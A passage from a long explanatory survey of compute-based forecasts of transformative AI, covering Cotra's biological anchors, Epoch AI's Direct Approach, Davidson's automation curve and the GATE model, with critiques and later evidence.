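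She made a similar adjustment to every anchor. She ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 1e27 to 1e28.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that a typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 1e4 FLOP per second. With 1e21 such animals alive at any time, their nervous systems together performed 1e25 FLOP per second for about 1e16 seconds, or 1e41 FLOP in total. She expected that engineers could use less computation, since natural selection is noisy and its populations are larger than a search for intelligence would need. However, the total leaves out the animals' environment, which anyone simulating evolution would also have to compute.

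Under the genome anchor, the model still runs at the brain-like speed but has only 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. Its horizon is 1 to 32 years. Cotra was skeptical that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of a larger model's training would need long examples.

The weights are her own judgments. She saw about an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon requirement or less would be enough, but could see how someone might say one third. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were still "very much in flux" and that she had put most of her effort into the structure.

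### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, rejected the method as a whole. He argued that the brain's computation doesn't tell us what a machine of a different design would need. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation obsolete. By analogy, people could build an airplane by 1920 that nobody could have built at any price in 1900. According to *Bio Anchors*, an online summary of the debate, Yudkowsky placed the right anchor for training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, and expected new methods to move AI toward the childhood end.

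Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defends the method, arguing that the anchors don't need to be exact. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the brain's speed. His methods show how much computing power would be enough, but the most efficient design might need much less.

The argument from bounds works better for running a model than for training one. The brain is proof that some physical system can think at its speed, but evolution is the only process known to have produced a brain from nothing. A human lifetime involves much less computation, but it begins with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Only the evolution anchor therefore comes close to a true upper bound, and at 1e41 FLOP it is 14 orders of magnitude above the largest physical training run of 2026. The medium-horizon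 anchor extrapolates from the neural networks of 2020 and could be too low.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) illustrates a possible upper bound for a narrower goal, matching the brain at any task that takes a second or less. Starting from Carlsmith's range, it calculates that 2e12 to 2e16 parameters should be enough. Cotra's 3e14 parameters fall near the middle of that range, but the agreement is weak support because both estimates use the same brain figures. The paper also projects that the largest training runs of the following decades could reach 1e28 to 1e34 physical FLOP, not counting gains from better algorithms.

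Another objection, from Epoch AI, is that the model's many free variables leave the compute requirement extremely uncertain. The six medians alone span 13 orders of magnitude, and the full distribution spans more than 20. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

A reply to Alexander, published the same month as his essay, argued that averaging helps only if the method behind the estimates is sound. If the method produces a total made up mostly of nematodes, which have no obvious bearing on how hard intelligence is to build, readers should doubt its other estimates too. The extreme estimates cancel out, so the result doesn't depend on them, but this adds no evidence for the estimates in the middle.

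A more favorable review, posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, compares the framework to a climate model in which people can change the inputs. Someone who thinks data is the real limit, for example, can raise the requirement and enter a forecast for how fast data collection will improve. The framework is therefore good for locating disagreements, but it can't settle them because it can accommodate almost any view.

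### Why the forecast date was too late

Cotra turned the requirement into a date by forecasting how quickly developers' compute and algorithms would improve. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. These assumptions gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

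Her forecast began with a $1 billion training run in 2025, which at 4e17 FLOP per dollar would use 4e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used 5e26 FLOP. Her figure for physical compute was therefore nearly right, although Grok 4 cost about half as much as she had assumed and used more than twice as many FLOP per dollar.

Alexander's February 2026 retrospective concludes that the main error was underestimating progress in algorithms. It uses figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025 to check a later model by Tom Davidson, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and 3-fold growth from better algorithms. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected only 3.6-fold growth in total. They had expected algorithms to improve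 by about 30 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 200 percent.

The expected 3.6-fold growth is hard to reconcile with the rates that Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. Each year, cheaper compute contributes a factor of 1.32, higher spending 1.41 and better algorithms about 1.3, which multiply to only 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall in this comparison and about three quarters in Alexander's. They are the largest error in both, but in the comparison with Cotra's rates, the forecast for physical compute was also much too low.

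The algorithm figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 program, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no model can yet do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a later estimate for language models of about 3.5-fold a year.

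The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had noticed this weakness. His main complaint was that the elaborate model really depended on the assumption that computer chips would keep getting cheaper, since even a very expensive method becomes affordable if that trend lasts long enough. He added that Cotra, by her own account, had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Alexander rejects the main complaint, because calculating when a trend will reach a given level is useful even if the trend is an assumption, but he agrees that the complicated model depended on a few rough guesses and that one of them ruined the forecast.

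A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose that the requirement is exactly 3e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and start from the 5e26 physical FLOP of Grok 4 in 2025:

| Annual growth in effective compute | Algorithmic part | Effective FLOP in 2025, in 2020 terms | Year that 3e34 is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.9e27 | 2044 |
| 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.9e27 | 2038 |
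| 10.7-fold | 3-fold | 1.2e29 | 2030 |

Every row uses the same requirement, so the 14-year difference comes entirely from growth rates. The calculation leaves out limits on spending and assumes constant growth, which becomes less likely over longer periods.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model also gives 2030 with the corrected figures. But that recalculation changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgment that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which reduced the effective compute needed for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. The 2030 date therefore doesn't confirm that the original anchors were right.

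### The requirement itself

The retrospective provides much less evidence about whether the anchors are correct. Alexander thinks they match how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression. Effective compute could have grown exactly as Cotra forecast even if the estimated requirement was wrong by a factor of a million in either direction.

The largest training runs have now reached the low end of Cotra's range. If algorithms have improved 3-fold a year since 2020, GPT-6 Astra's run of nearly 1e27 physical FLOP is equivalent to about 7e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, some 70 times the lifetime anchor's median. That would count against the lifetime anchor, because the world economy is not growing anywhere near 30 percent a year, but the evidence would be weak because companies need time to put a new model to work. At Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year,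 the same run is equivalent to about 5e27 FLOP, which is below the median.

It isn't clear which rate applies here. The fast estimates come from tasks that researchers were working on directly, and efficiency might have improved more slowly for the abilities AI still needs to become transformative. The correction that brings the forecast date forward therefore depends on an assumption that Cotra had a reason to doubt.

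Evidence about horizons is just as hard to interpret. Alexander cites measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, showing that models have progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours. He concludes that this rules out the "seconds" anchor, since models can already do tasks that short and have not transformed the world. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples needed to train it. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can complete tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence that short examples are enough.

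People also disagree about whether AI progress since 2020 has followed the path the framework assumed. Alexander argues that it has, since scaling laws have mostly held and no breakthrough of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred. In the critical reply, reasoning models count as such a breakthrough, because GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Others answer that longer thinking soon becomes too expensive to replace larger training runs, and that the improvement was small compared with the many orders of magnitude gained from pretraining.

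Reasoning models expose a gap in the framework, whether or not they amount to a new paradigm. The framework gives the requirement as a single total for training compute, but a developer can now get the same performance with less training compute and more inference compute. A threshold in training FLOP therefore also depends on how much inference compute the user has available for each task.

The short-horizon anchor will be the next one tested. Its median of 1e31 FLOP is about 14 times GPT-6 Astra's effective compute in 2020 terms, if algorithms improved 3-fold a year. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the largest run would pass that median in a little over a year.

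## Estimates based on how well a model imitates human text

Another method estimates the compute requirement from a model's loss. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how low the loss must fall before a skilled judge could no longer tell the model's writing from an expert's. They then used the Chinchilla scaling law to convert that loss into training compute. Epoch AI, where they worked, calls this method the Direct Approach.

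### Why imitation gives an upper bound

The method assumes that a model whose writing is indistinguishable from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert. If the model's scientific papers contained more bad arguments than a scientist's, a judge could use those arguments to identify it. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test because it considered automating science the most likely way for software alone to transform the economy.

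A model can match experts without being able to imitate them. For example, a program can play the board game Go superbly and still make moves that no person would make. Imitating experts is one way to match them, but it may take more compute than other ways, so the compute needed to imitate them is an upper bound on the compute needed to do their work.

Barnett and Besiroglu measure imitation by a model's *k-performance*, the average amount of output a judge must see to identify the model reliably. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to distinguish a program from another grandmaster. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program would pass as a grandmaster in almost any single game and probably plays about as well as one.

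### How many tokens a judge needs

Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a human expert and the model are to write each token, given the text so far. Call these probabilities p and q. The judge starts with even odds and adds up the evidence:

log-odds that a human wrote the text = sum over tokens of log(p/q)

If a human wrote the text, the average of log(p/q) is the *KL divergence* between human text and the model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A language model's loss equals the unpredictability of human text plus this divergence. If the constant E in the Chinchilla formula represents that unpredictability, the reducible loss is the average evidence per token that a human wrote the text.

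A judge who wants 90 percent confidence stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which takes log 9, or 2.197, units of evidence. Such a judge is right nine times in ten, so the average evidence in the right direction at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197, or 1.758. A theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald says that this average equals the average number of tokens read times the average evidence per token. Therefore

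tokens needed by an ideal judge = 1.758 / reducible loss

Wald's result applies to independent samples, but words in a text depend on one another. Barnett and Besiroglu get around this by treating language as a process whose statistics stay the same throughout a text, so that a long enough sample represents the whole, though they acknowledge that real language doesn't fit this assumption.

Human judges need more text, because they overlook most of the evidence or give it too little weight. Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal number of tokens by a constant *slowdown factor*:

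tokens needed by a human judge = slowdown × 1.758 / reducible loss

Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 under the corrected constants. An ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to distinguish Chinchilla's text from human text, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 560 tokens, or a page of text.

### A worked example

Suppose a model must pass for an expert over 20,000 tokens, before a judge with a slowdown of 50 who stops at 90 percent confidence. The reducible loss can then be at most 50 × 1.758 / 20,000, or 0.0044, about one thirty-sixth of Chinchilla's. The best split between parameters and data gives the following requirements, in physical FLOP with 2022 algorithms:

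| | Constants printed in 2022 | Same constants before rounding | Constants corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4e15 | 4e15 | 2e15 |
| Training tokens | 5e18 | 2e18 | 2e16 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2e35 | 6e34 | 3e32 |

The correction reduces the requirement by a factor of 400, almost entirely because the model needs 200 times less data. Rounding alone accounts for a factor of two. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded constants in comments that Hoffmann's team left in the source file of the 2022 paper.

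This also affected the public debate. *Will scaling work?*, a 2023 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has a fictional skeptic argue that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 1e35 FLOP, and therefore 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. With the corrected constants, it would take closer to 500 times more.

Even the corrected figure depends on a few data points. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs with unusually high losses, all of which had used very little data for the size of the model. *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), a guide to the Direct Approach by the research group Convergence Analysis, lists the constants with those runs included. Those constants would lower the requirement in the example to roughly 1e31 FLOP.

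The extrapolation is also very long. A run of 3e32 FLOP is about 500 million times the size of Chinchilla's training run, and the runs used for the fit were even smaller. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four sets of scaling data, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and found curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The estimates could differ far more when extrapolated by a factor of several hundred million.

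It would also be hard to confirm that a model had reached the target, because the standard error of E is nearly seven times the reducible loss that the example allows.

### The guesses behind the forecast

Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown factor or the required length, so they polled their colleagues and averaged the answers. The 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 289 for the slowdown factor, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length. The medians are close to the values in the example. Epoch AI used the typical scientific paper, which it put at 5,600 tokens, as its reference point for the length, but the median guess is nearly four times that.

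The result depends only on the ratio of text length to slowdown. A tenfold increase in that ratio requires a tenfold reduction in reducible loss, which takes about 400,000 times as much compute under the corrected constants and 3 million times as much under the original ones. The easiest combination of the four percentiles, a short text and a slow judge, gives 5e23 FLOP with the corrected constants, slightly less than Chinchilla's training compute. The hardest gives 2e41 FLOP, about equal to Cotra's evolution anchor.

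The full distribution is almost as wide. If the two guesses are independent, the original constants give a median of about 1e35 FLOP, with 70 percent of the probability between 7e27 and 2e42. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the forum post that introduced the method, Barnett gave a narrower personal central estimate of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 1e40 a reasonable hard upper bound.

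About 7 percent of the distribution falls below 1e25 FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training run at the time. As a result, an early version of the forecast gave a 12 percent chance that transformative AI already existed. Deleting only the values below 1e25 would have left the values just above it unchanged, even though the failure of a 1e25 run to transform the economy also makes a requirement of 2e25 less likely.

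Barnett and Besiroglu modeled the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. Each year without transformative AI lowers its estimated chance at the scale of that year's training runs and at nearby scales. Epoch AI's online version of the model included eight such years at 1e17 FLOP, two at 1e23 and one at 1e25.

The method gives an upper bound, but Epoch AI wanted a central estimate, so it then made a second adjustment. It moved every requirement toward 1e25 FLOP, keeping five sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude (for example, 1e32 FLOP became 1e30). Epoch AI argued that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models that predict text remained dominant, but it gave no derivation for the fraction.

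The online model compared these requirements, stated in effective FLOP relative to 2023, with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. It began with a $61 million training run in 2023 and limited spending on later runs to a small share of world output. Its final version gave a 57 percent probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI said these figures came from extrapolating trends and were not its authors' overall views.

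Convergence Analysis tested an earlier version with a median of 2033. The original 10th and 90th percentiles for the slowdown were 6.6 and 433. Changing them to 5 and 100 moved the median to 2039, and changing them to 2 and 5 moved it to 2076. Requiring ten times as much text moved it to 2057. In a separate notebook with somewhat different assumptions, the corrected Chinchilla constants moved the median from 2054 to 2044.

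These shifts of decades come from inputs that nobody had measured, though Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90 percent of the time. Researchers could then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need.

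### Whether the figure is really an upper bound

Barnett expected many of the objections. He thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but that the existing models were probably worse. His main defense was that the figure is an upper bound and does not describe how anyone will build transformative AI.

Because this estimate is an upper bound, it would still hold if another method needed less compute. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, since it rewards a model for solving a problem whether or not the solution looks human. If it produces transformative AI with 1e29 FLOP, an upper bound of 3e32 FLOP is still correct, though not very informative.

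The defense doesn't work against objections that imply the true requirement could be higher. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised one such objection in his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), noting that a model might be nearly indistinguishable from a human most of the time but occasionally make a mistake that reveals it isn't human, as image generators did when they drew misshapen hands.

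The formula can greatly overestimate how much text a judge needs. Suppose a model writes exactly like an expert, except that one token in every thousand is a blunder no expert would make. The blunders raise its loss by only about 0.001. According to the formula, a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need 88,000 tokens to identify the model, so it easily passes the 20,000-token test. But the model makes about 20 blunders in 20,000 tokens, and a judge who can recognize them needs only about a thousand tokens to identify it.

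The formula fails here because it applies the same slowdown to every kind of evidence. People may barely notice a slight preference for certain words but spot an absurd claim immediately. Absurd claims also harm a scientist's work more than odd word choices do. A model could therefore reach the target loss and still be too unreliable to replace an expert.

Sempere also objected to treating human judges as ideal judges who just update slowly, because judges who knew how slow they were could correct for it by updating faster. He thought it more likely that people sometimes count evidence toward the wrong side, in which case more text might not help them much.

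Commenters on Barnett's post objected that the constant E, the lowest loss that one type of model can reach on one collection of text, may be higher than the true unpredictability of human writing. Barnett agreed that this was likely for existing models, partly because they can use only a limited amount of preceding text. In that case, the reducible loss would understate the evidence available to the judge, and the bound would be too low.

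Chinchilla's scaling law also describes internet text, not scientific papers. One commenter pointed out that additional text unrelated to science could keep lowering a model's average loss without improving its scientific ability. Barnett had no scaling data for scientific text and said he would like some.

Finally, a scientific paper is much shorter than the work behind it. Other commenters noted that a short equation can take a long chain of reasoning to find, and that most research requires observing the world. Barnett replied that a model couldn't reliably produce good papers without doing the reasoning, and that he was trying to predict when models could think reliably over long sequences. He conceded that a large economic effect might not follow immediately. The bound therefore applies at most to the reasoning part of research.

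### What the models of 2026 imply

Evidence since 2023 suggests that no single slowdown factor fits all human judges. Most people can barely tell AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. People who use language models daily for writing did much better.

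Professional experience helps people recognize AI text less than expected. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists a study of academic writing in which university lecturers recognized 57 percent of the AI texts and 64 percent of the human ones. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that readers could not distinguish news fragments written by people from those written by six language models, some with only 7 billion parameters. Its design was weak for this comparison because about 98 percent of the fragments were machine-written.

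Small models from 2023 can thus fool ordinary readers over a few paragraphs, even though they are not competent journalists. The assumption that a model is competent if its text cannot be told apart from a human's holds only when the judge is demanding and the text is long.

The best judges of whether a human or an AI wrote a text are now AI models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on single documents averaging 751 words, or about 1,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

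The Direct Approach would have predicted lower accuracy than this from a judge with a slowdown of 50. With the corrected constants, a run of 1e27 FLOP using 2022 methods would have a reducible loss of about 0.042. A thousand tokens would then give this judge 0.84 units of evidence, enough for about 70 percent confidence. Either the best judges have a slowdown far below 50, or the models' writing is easier to tell from human text than their pretraining loss implies.

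The second explanation is probably at least partly right. Training after pretraining gives models recognizable styles. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98 percent of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A distinctive style makes a model easy to identify but is weak evidence of whether it can do a scientist's job.

Better judges also create a problem for the method, because they raise the estimated requirement even though the scientific work is no harder. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be arbitrarily strong and to use tools, which would now include Gemini 4 Carbon. In the worked example, reducing the slowdown from 50 to 5 raises the requirement from 3e32 to about 1e38 FLOP. Desai and colleagues also found that models' accuracy at this task closely tracks their general ability, so the bound may keep rising as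 AI improves.

Meanwhile, models have acquired valuable skills while remaining easy to tell apart from humans. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews submitted to a machine learning conference, from the text alone. Few if any human readers could do that. The same study shows that a model can easily recognize AI prose, so the point of the Go example also applies to language.

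These skills don't yet let models replace skilled workers. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from its own work. Current models therefore don't show that the bound is far too high, though their progress without closely imitating human text makes it more plausible that it is.

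Existing models can't show that the bound is too low either. That would take a model that was trained with the required effective compute and still couldn't do the work, and their training runs are too small. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2022, GPT-6 Astra's run of nearly 1e27 physical FLOP is equivalent to about 8e28 FLOP in 2022 terms. The example's corrected requirement is almost 4,000 times larger than that, and the original requirement is 1.5 million times larger.

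## How compute translates into the share of work AI can do

The brain and imitation estimates each give a single amount of training compute at which AI becomes transformative. But AI could do a fifth of all work well before training runs reached that amount, and the revenue would help pay for larger runs. Some models therefore replace the threshold with a curve that gives the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute.

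### Davidson's framework

Tom Davidson built a model of this kind at Open Philanthropy in 2023, extending Cotra's. He assumed that an AI able to automate all cognitive tasks would take about 1e36 effective FLOP to train, relative to 2022 algorithms, in line with her estimates. He then added feedback, so that as AI becomes able to do more tasks, investors spend more on it and AI does part of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

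AI can "automate" a task, in the sense used here, if organizations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working methods, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. The curve therefore shows what AI could take over, and actual use may lag behind. The model weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so "20 percent of tasks" means tasks that accounted for 20 percent of that pay.

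The *effective compute gap* is the ratio of the effective compute needed to automate all tasks to the amount needed to automate the first 20 percent. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, which puts 20 percent automation at 1e32 effective FLOP. The gap largely determines how long the transition lasts. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, crossing four orders of magnitude takes about 3.7 years. Crossing one takes 11 months, and crossing nine takes more than eight years.

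No AI had reached the lower end of the gap, automating 20 percent of tasks, so Davidson estimated the gap's width indirectly, from seven considerations. One was that the largest training runs of 2022 used about 1e24 FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude below the full requirement. Those models seemed far from the lower end, so he subtracted three orders of magnitude from the 12, which left a gap of at most nine.

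Differences between people suggest a much narrower gap between the compute AI needs to do the easiest jobs and the compute it needs to do all jobs. Someone of low ability might manage the least demanding fifth of jobs, and human brains differ in size and number of neurons by less than a factor of ten. But models could already write better than many people while failing at things almost anyone can do, so human differences may be a poor guide to the order in which AI becomes able to do different jobs.

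Comparisons between AI systems suggest a wider gap in compute between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Each new generation of GPT models took roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks seems a larger step than one generation. The type of training also affects how much compute is needed. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as GPT-1 but took some 20,000 times as much compute to train. If the hardest tasks need training like AlphaStar's, they could take far more compute than the easiest.

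Davidson settled on a probability distribution for the gap that runs from one to nine orders of magnitude and peaks around four. The considerations behind it rule out extreme values but don't measure the gap, because nobody had yet watched AI take over tasks as compute grew.

The model's code calculates the whole curve from the requirement and the gap. It computes a few points and connects them with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the result for Davidson's best guesses and for the lower requirement in a 2025 update, in effective FLOP relative to 2022 algorithms.

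| Share of tasks AI can automate | Davidson, 2023 | With the 2025 requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Automation begins | 1e30 | 2e26 |
| 5% | 4e30 | 7e26 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 3e27 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 2e28 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 1e30 |
| 100% | 1e36 | 2e32 |

With Davidson's values, AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks around 2036 and all of them around 2040.

### The 2025 update

Davidson's curve hangs from its upper end, the 1e36 FLOP that came from comparisons with biology. The 2025 update instead fixed its lower end, using models that already existed, in three steps:

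1. The best models of late 2024 had about 1e27 effective FLOP, relative to 2022 algorithms. This figure comes from published data on Meta's Llama 3.1 and from guesses about OpenAI's o1 based on its price.
2. These models could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.
3. Davidson's curve covers about six orders of magnitude between 1 and 100 percent, and somewhat less from 2.5 percent. Full automation therefore takes about 2e32 effective FLOP.

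The requirement fell by a factor of 5,000. The update also raised the growth of effective compute, before any help from AI research, from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year (Alexander's retrospective uses 10.7-fold). Running Davidson's model with each change separately shows how much each one matters:

| Requirement (effective FLOP, 2022 algorithms) | Annual growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
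| 1e36 | 2.5-fold | 2040 |
| 1e36 | 12-fold | late 2034 |
| 2e32 | 2.5-fold | 2032 |
| 2e32 | 12-fold | late 2028 |

The lower requirement alone brings the date forward by eight years, more than the faster growth does. The update's headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

So a lot depends on the 2.5 percent figure, but the evidence for it is thin. In tests by METR, 2024 models matched human researchers who had about four hours to work on a machine learning problem. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected early automation to come mainly from software engineering. Neither result measures the share of tasks AI can do. The update adds a plausibility check based on pay. If AI could do 1 percent of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, that researcher might pay about $500 a month for it, which seemed realistic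 or even low. But people also pay for tools that help with a task without doing it for them.

The exact percentage matters less than the judgment that it was above zero. On Davidson's original curve, a model with 1e27 effective FLOP can't automate anything, because it is a thousand times too small. Anyone who believes that such models could do some AI research must therefore lower the whole curve by at least a factor of 1,000. A starting share of 1 percent then gives a requirement of about 5e32 effective FLOP, and a share of 10 percent gives about 3e31, a difference of only a little over a year at 12-fold annual growth.

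The width of the curve matters more. The update's conservative scenario combines a starting share of 1 percent with a gap of eight orders of magnitude between 1 and 100 percent, which raises the requirement to 1e35. Davidson expected the step from 1 to 20 percent to be at least about as large as the step from 20 to 100 percent, but his code makes it only half as large. If both steps are four orders of magnitude, a starting share of 2.5 percent implies a requirement of about 1e34, roughly 50 times the update's figure.

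AI research may also be a poor sample of cognitive work. Much of it is programming, where a computer can check the results, and reinforcement learning improves such skills the most. If models are further ahead in AI research than in law or management, 2.5 percent of AI research corresponds to less than 2.5 percent of cognitive work in general, and automating all cognitive work would take more than 2e32.

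### Criticisms of the curve

One critic found that the model's code makes the compute required for the easiest tasks depend on the compute required for the hardest. Suppose new evidence shows that automating all tasks takes 1e39 FLOP instead of 1e36, while the requirement for 20 percent stays at 1e32. The compute needed for 5 percent should not change, but in the code it falls from 4e30 to 3e29 because the same formula stretches the whole curve. Investors in the model start spending heavily once AI can automate 6 percent of tasks, so evidence that full automation is harder makes the investment boom arrive about two and a half years earlier.

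The critic also rejected one of Davidson's main conclusions, that a slower transition means earlier full automation for a fixed requirement. In the model, a wider gap brings the first automation forward, which attracts money and speeds up research. But in reality, whatever widens the gap might also slow the research. If people must still do many tasks that AI can't, those tasks could hold up AI research too. When the critic widened the gap, made human work harder to replace and removed the option of trading training compute for inference compute, the transition became slower and full automation came later.

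Another objection is that the curve covers the tasks of the early 2020s, but automation may create new ones that AI can't do. Davidson suggested including such tasks in the requirement and giving automated tasks less weight. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on when AI arrives and what it has already changed, both of which the model is supposed to predict.

These objections weaken the model's forecasts of timing more than its basic idea. A different curve could avoid the problem in the code, but someone would still have to choose its shape without data.

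### GATE

Epoch AI, which built the interactive version of Davidson's model, published its own model in 2025. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links investment in AI to automation and automation to economic growth. Its automation curve has three parts:

share = f₀, if C ≤ T/10^Δ

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C × 10^Δ/T)/Δ, if C is between T/10^Δ and T

share = 1, if C > T

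C is the effective training compute of the best AI, T is the amount needed to automate all tasks, and f₀ is the share of tasks that machines can do at the start. The share stays at f₀ until C reaches a lower threshold, then rises by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in C. The effective compute gap, Δ, is the number of orders of magnitude between that threshold and T.

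By default, T is 10^36.5 (about 3e36) effective FLOP, measured relative to algorithms at the start of 2025. Users can choose any value from 1e33 to 1e41. The starting share f₀ is 10 percent, based partly on how much the world spends on computing, so it includes work that ordinary software took over long ago.

*GATE* sets the gap as a fraction of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the full requirement. The appendix text gives this fraction as 0.52 (a table on the same page gives 0.55). The starting run is 5e25 FLOP, so the distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude and the gap, using 0.52, is 5.6. New automation begins at about 8e30 effective FLOP, and every tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points. AI can do 20 percent of tasks at about 3e31 and half of them at about 2e33.

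The justification for the gap is somewhat circular, because an expectation about timing sets the compute threshold that the model then uses to predict timing. Epoch AI cites studies suggesting that AI could automate a substantial share of work over the next decade. On current trends, a decade adds about five orders of magnitude of compute, which puts the start of large-scale automation at 10^30.5 FLOP and gives a fraction of about 0.55.

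The default requirement also assumes the algorithms of 2020, because Epoch AI took it from Cotra, but the model measures effective compute relative to 2025. The appendix makes no adjustment for the difference. If algorithms improved threefold a year, five years of progress would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 240, to 1.3e34. If they improved 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, it would fall by less than a factor of four.

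Like Davidson's model, *GATE* lets inference compute stand in for training compute:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the compute of the largest training run, ι is the multiple by which developers increase inference compute on a task, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training, set to 2 by default. If the largest run used 1e30 FLOP, a hundred times as much inference would let AI do tasks that normally require a run of 1e31 FLOP. The estimates that Ord used imply an m of 1.5, which would reduce the hundredfold increase to about 32-fold.

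By default, ι can't exceed 100,000, so extra inference can make up for at most a factor of about 316 in training compute. Tasks beyond that limit remain impossible until someone trains a larger model. Within the limit, a task that requires ten times the compute of the largest training run takes 100 times as much inference as it would on a model that was large enough, which reduces the number of digital workers that a given stock of chips can support.

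Even with the maximum multiplier of 316, the default curve implies no new automation by 2026. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, GPT-6 Astra has about 6e27 effective FLOP, measured against algorithms from the start of 2025. Applying the multiplier gives 2e30, about a quarter of the lower threshold.

### Tasks that AI does only in part

Both models treat a task as something that AI either can or can't automate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that this is often the wrong way to model a company's decision. Under scaling laws, each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a company may do best to stop at a good but imperfect system and pay people to handle the remaining cases. Partial automation can therefore be the cheapest option permanently, even where full automation is technically possible.

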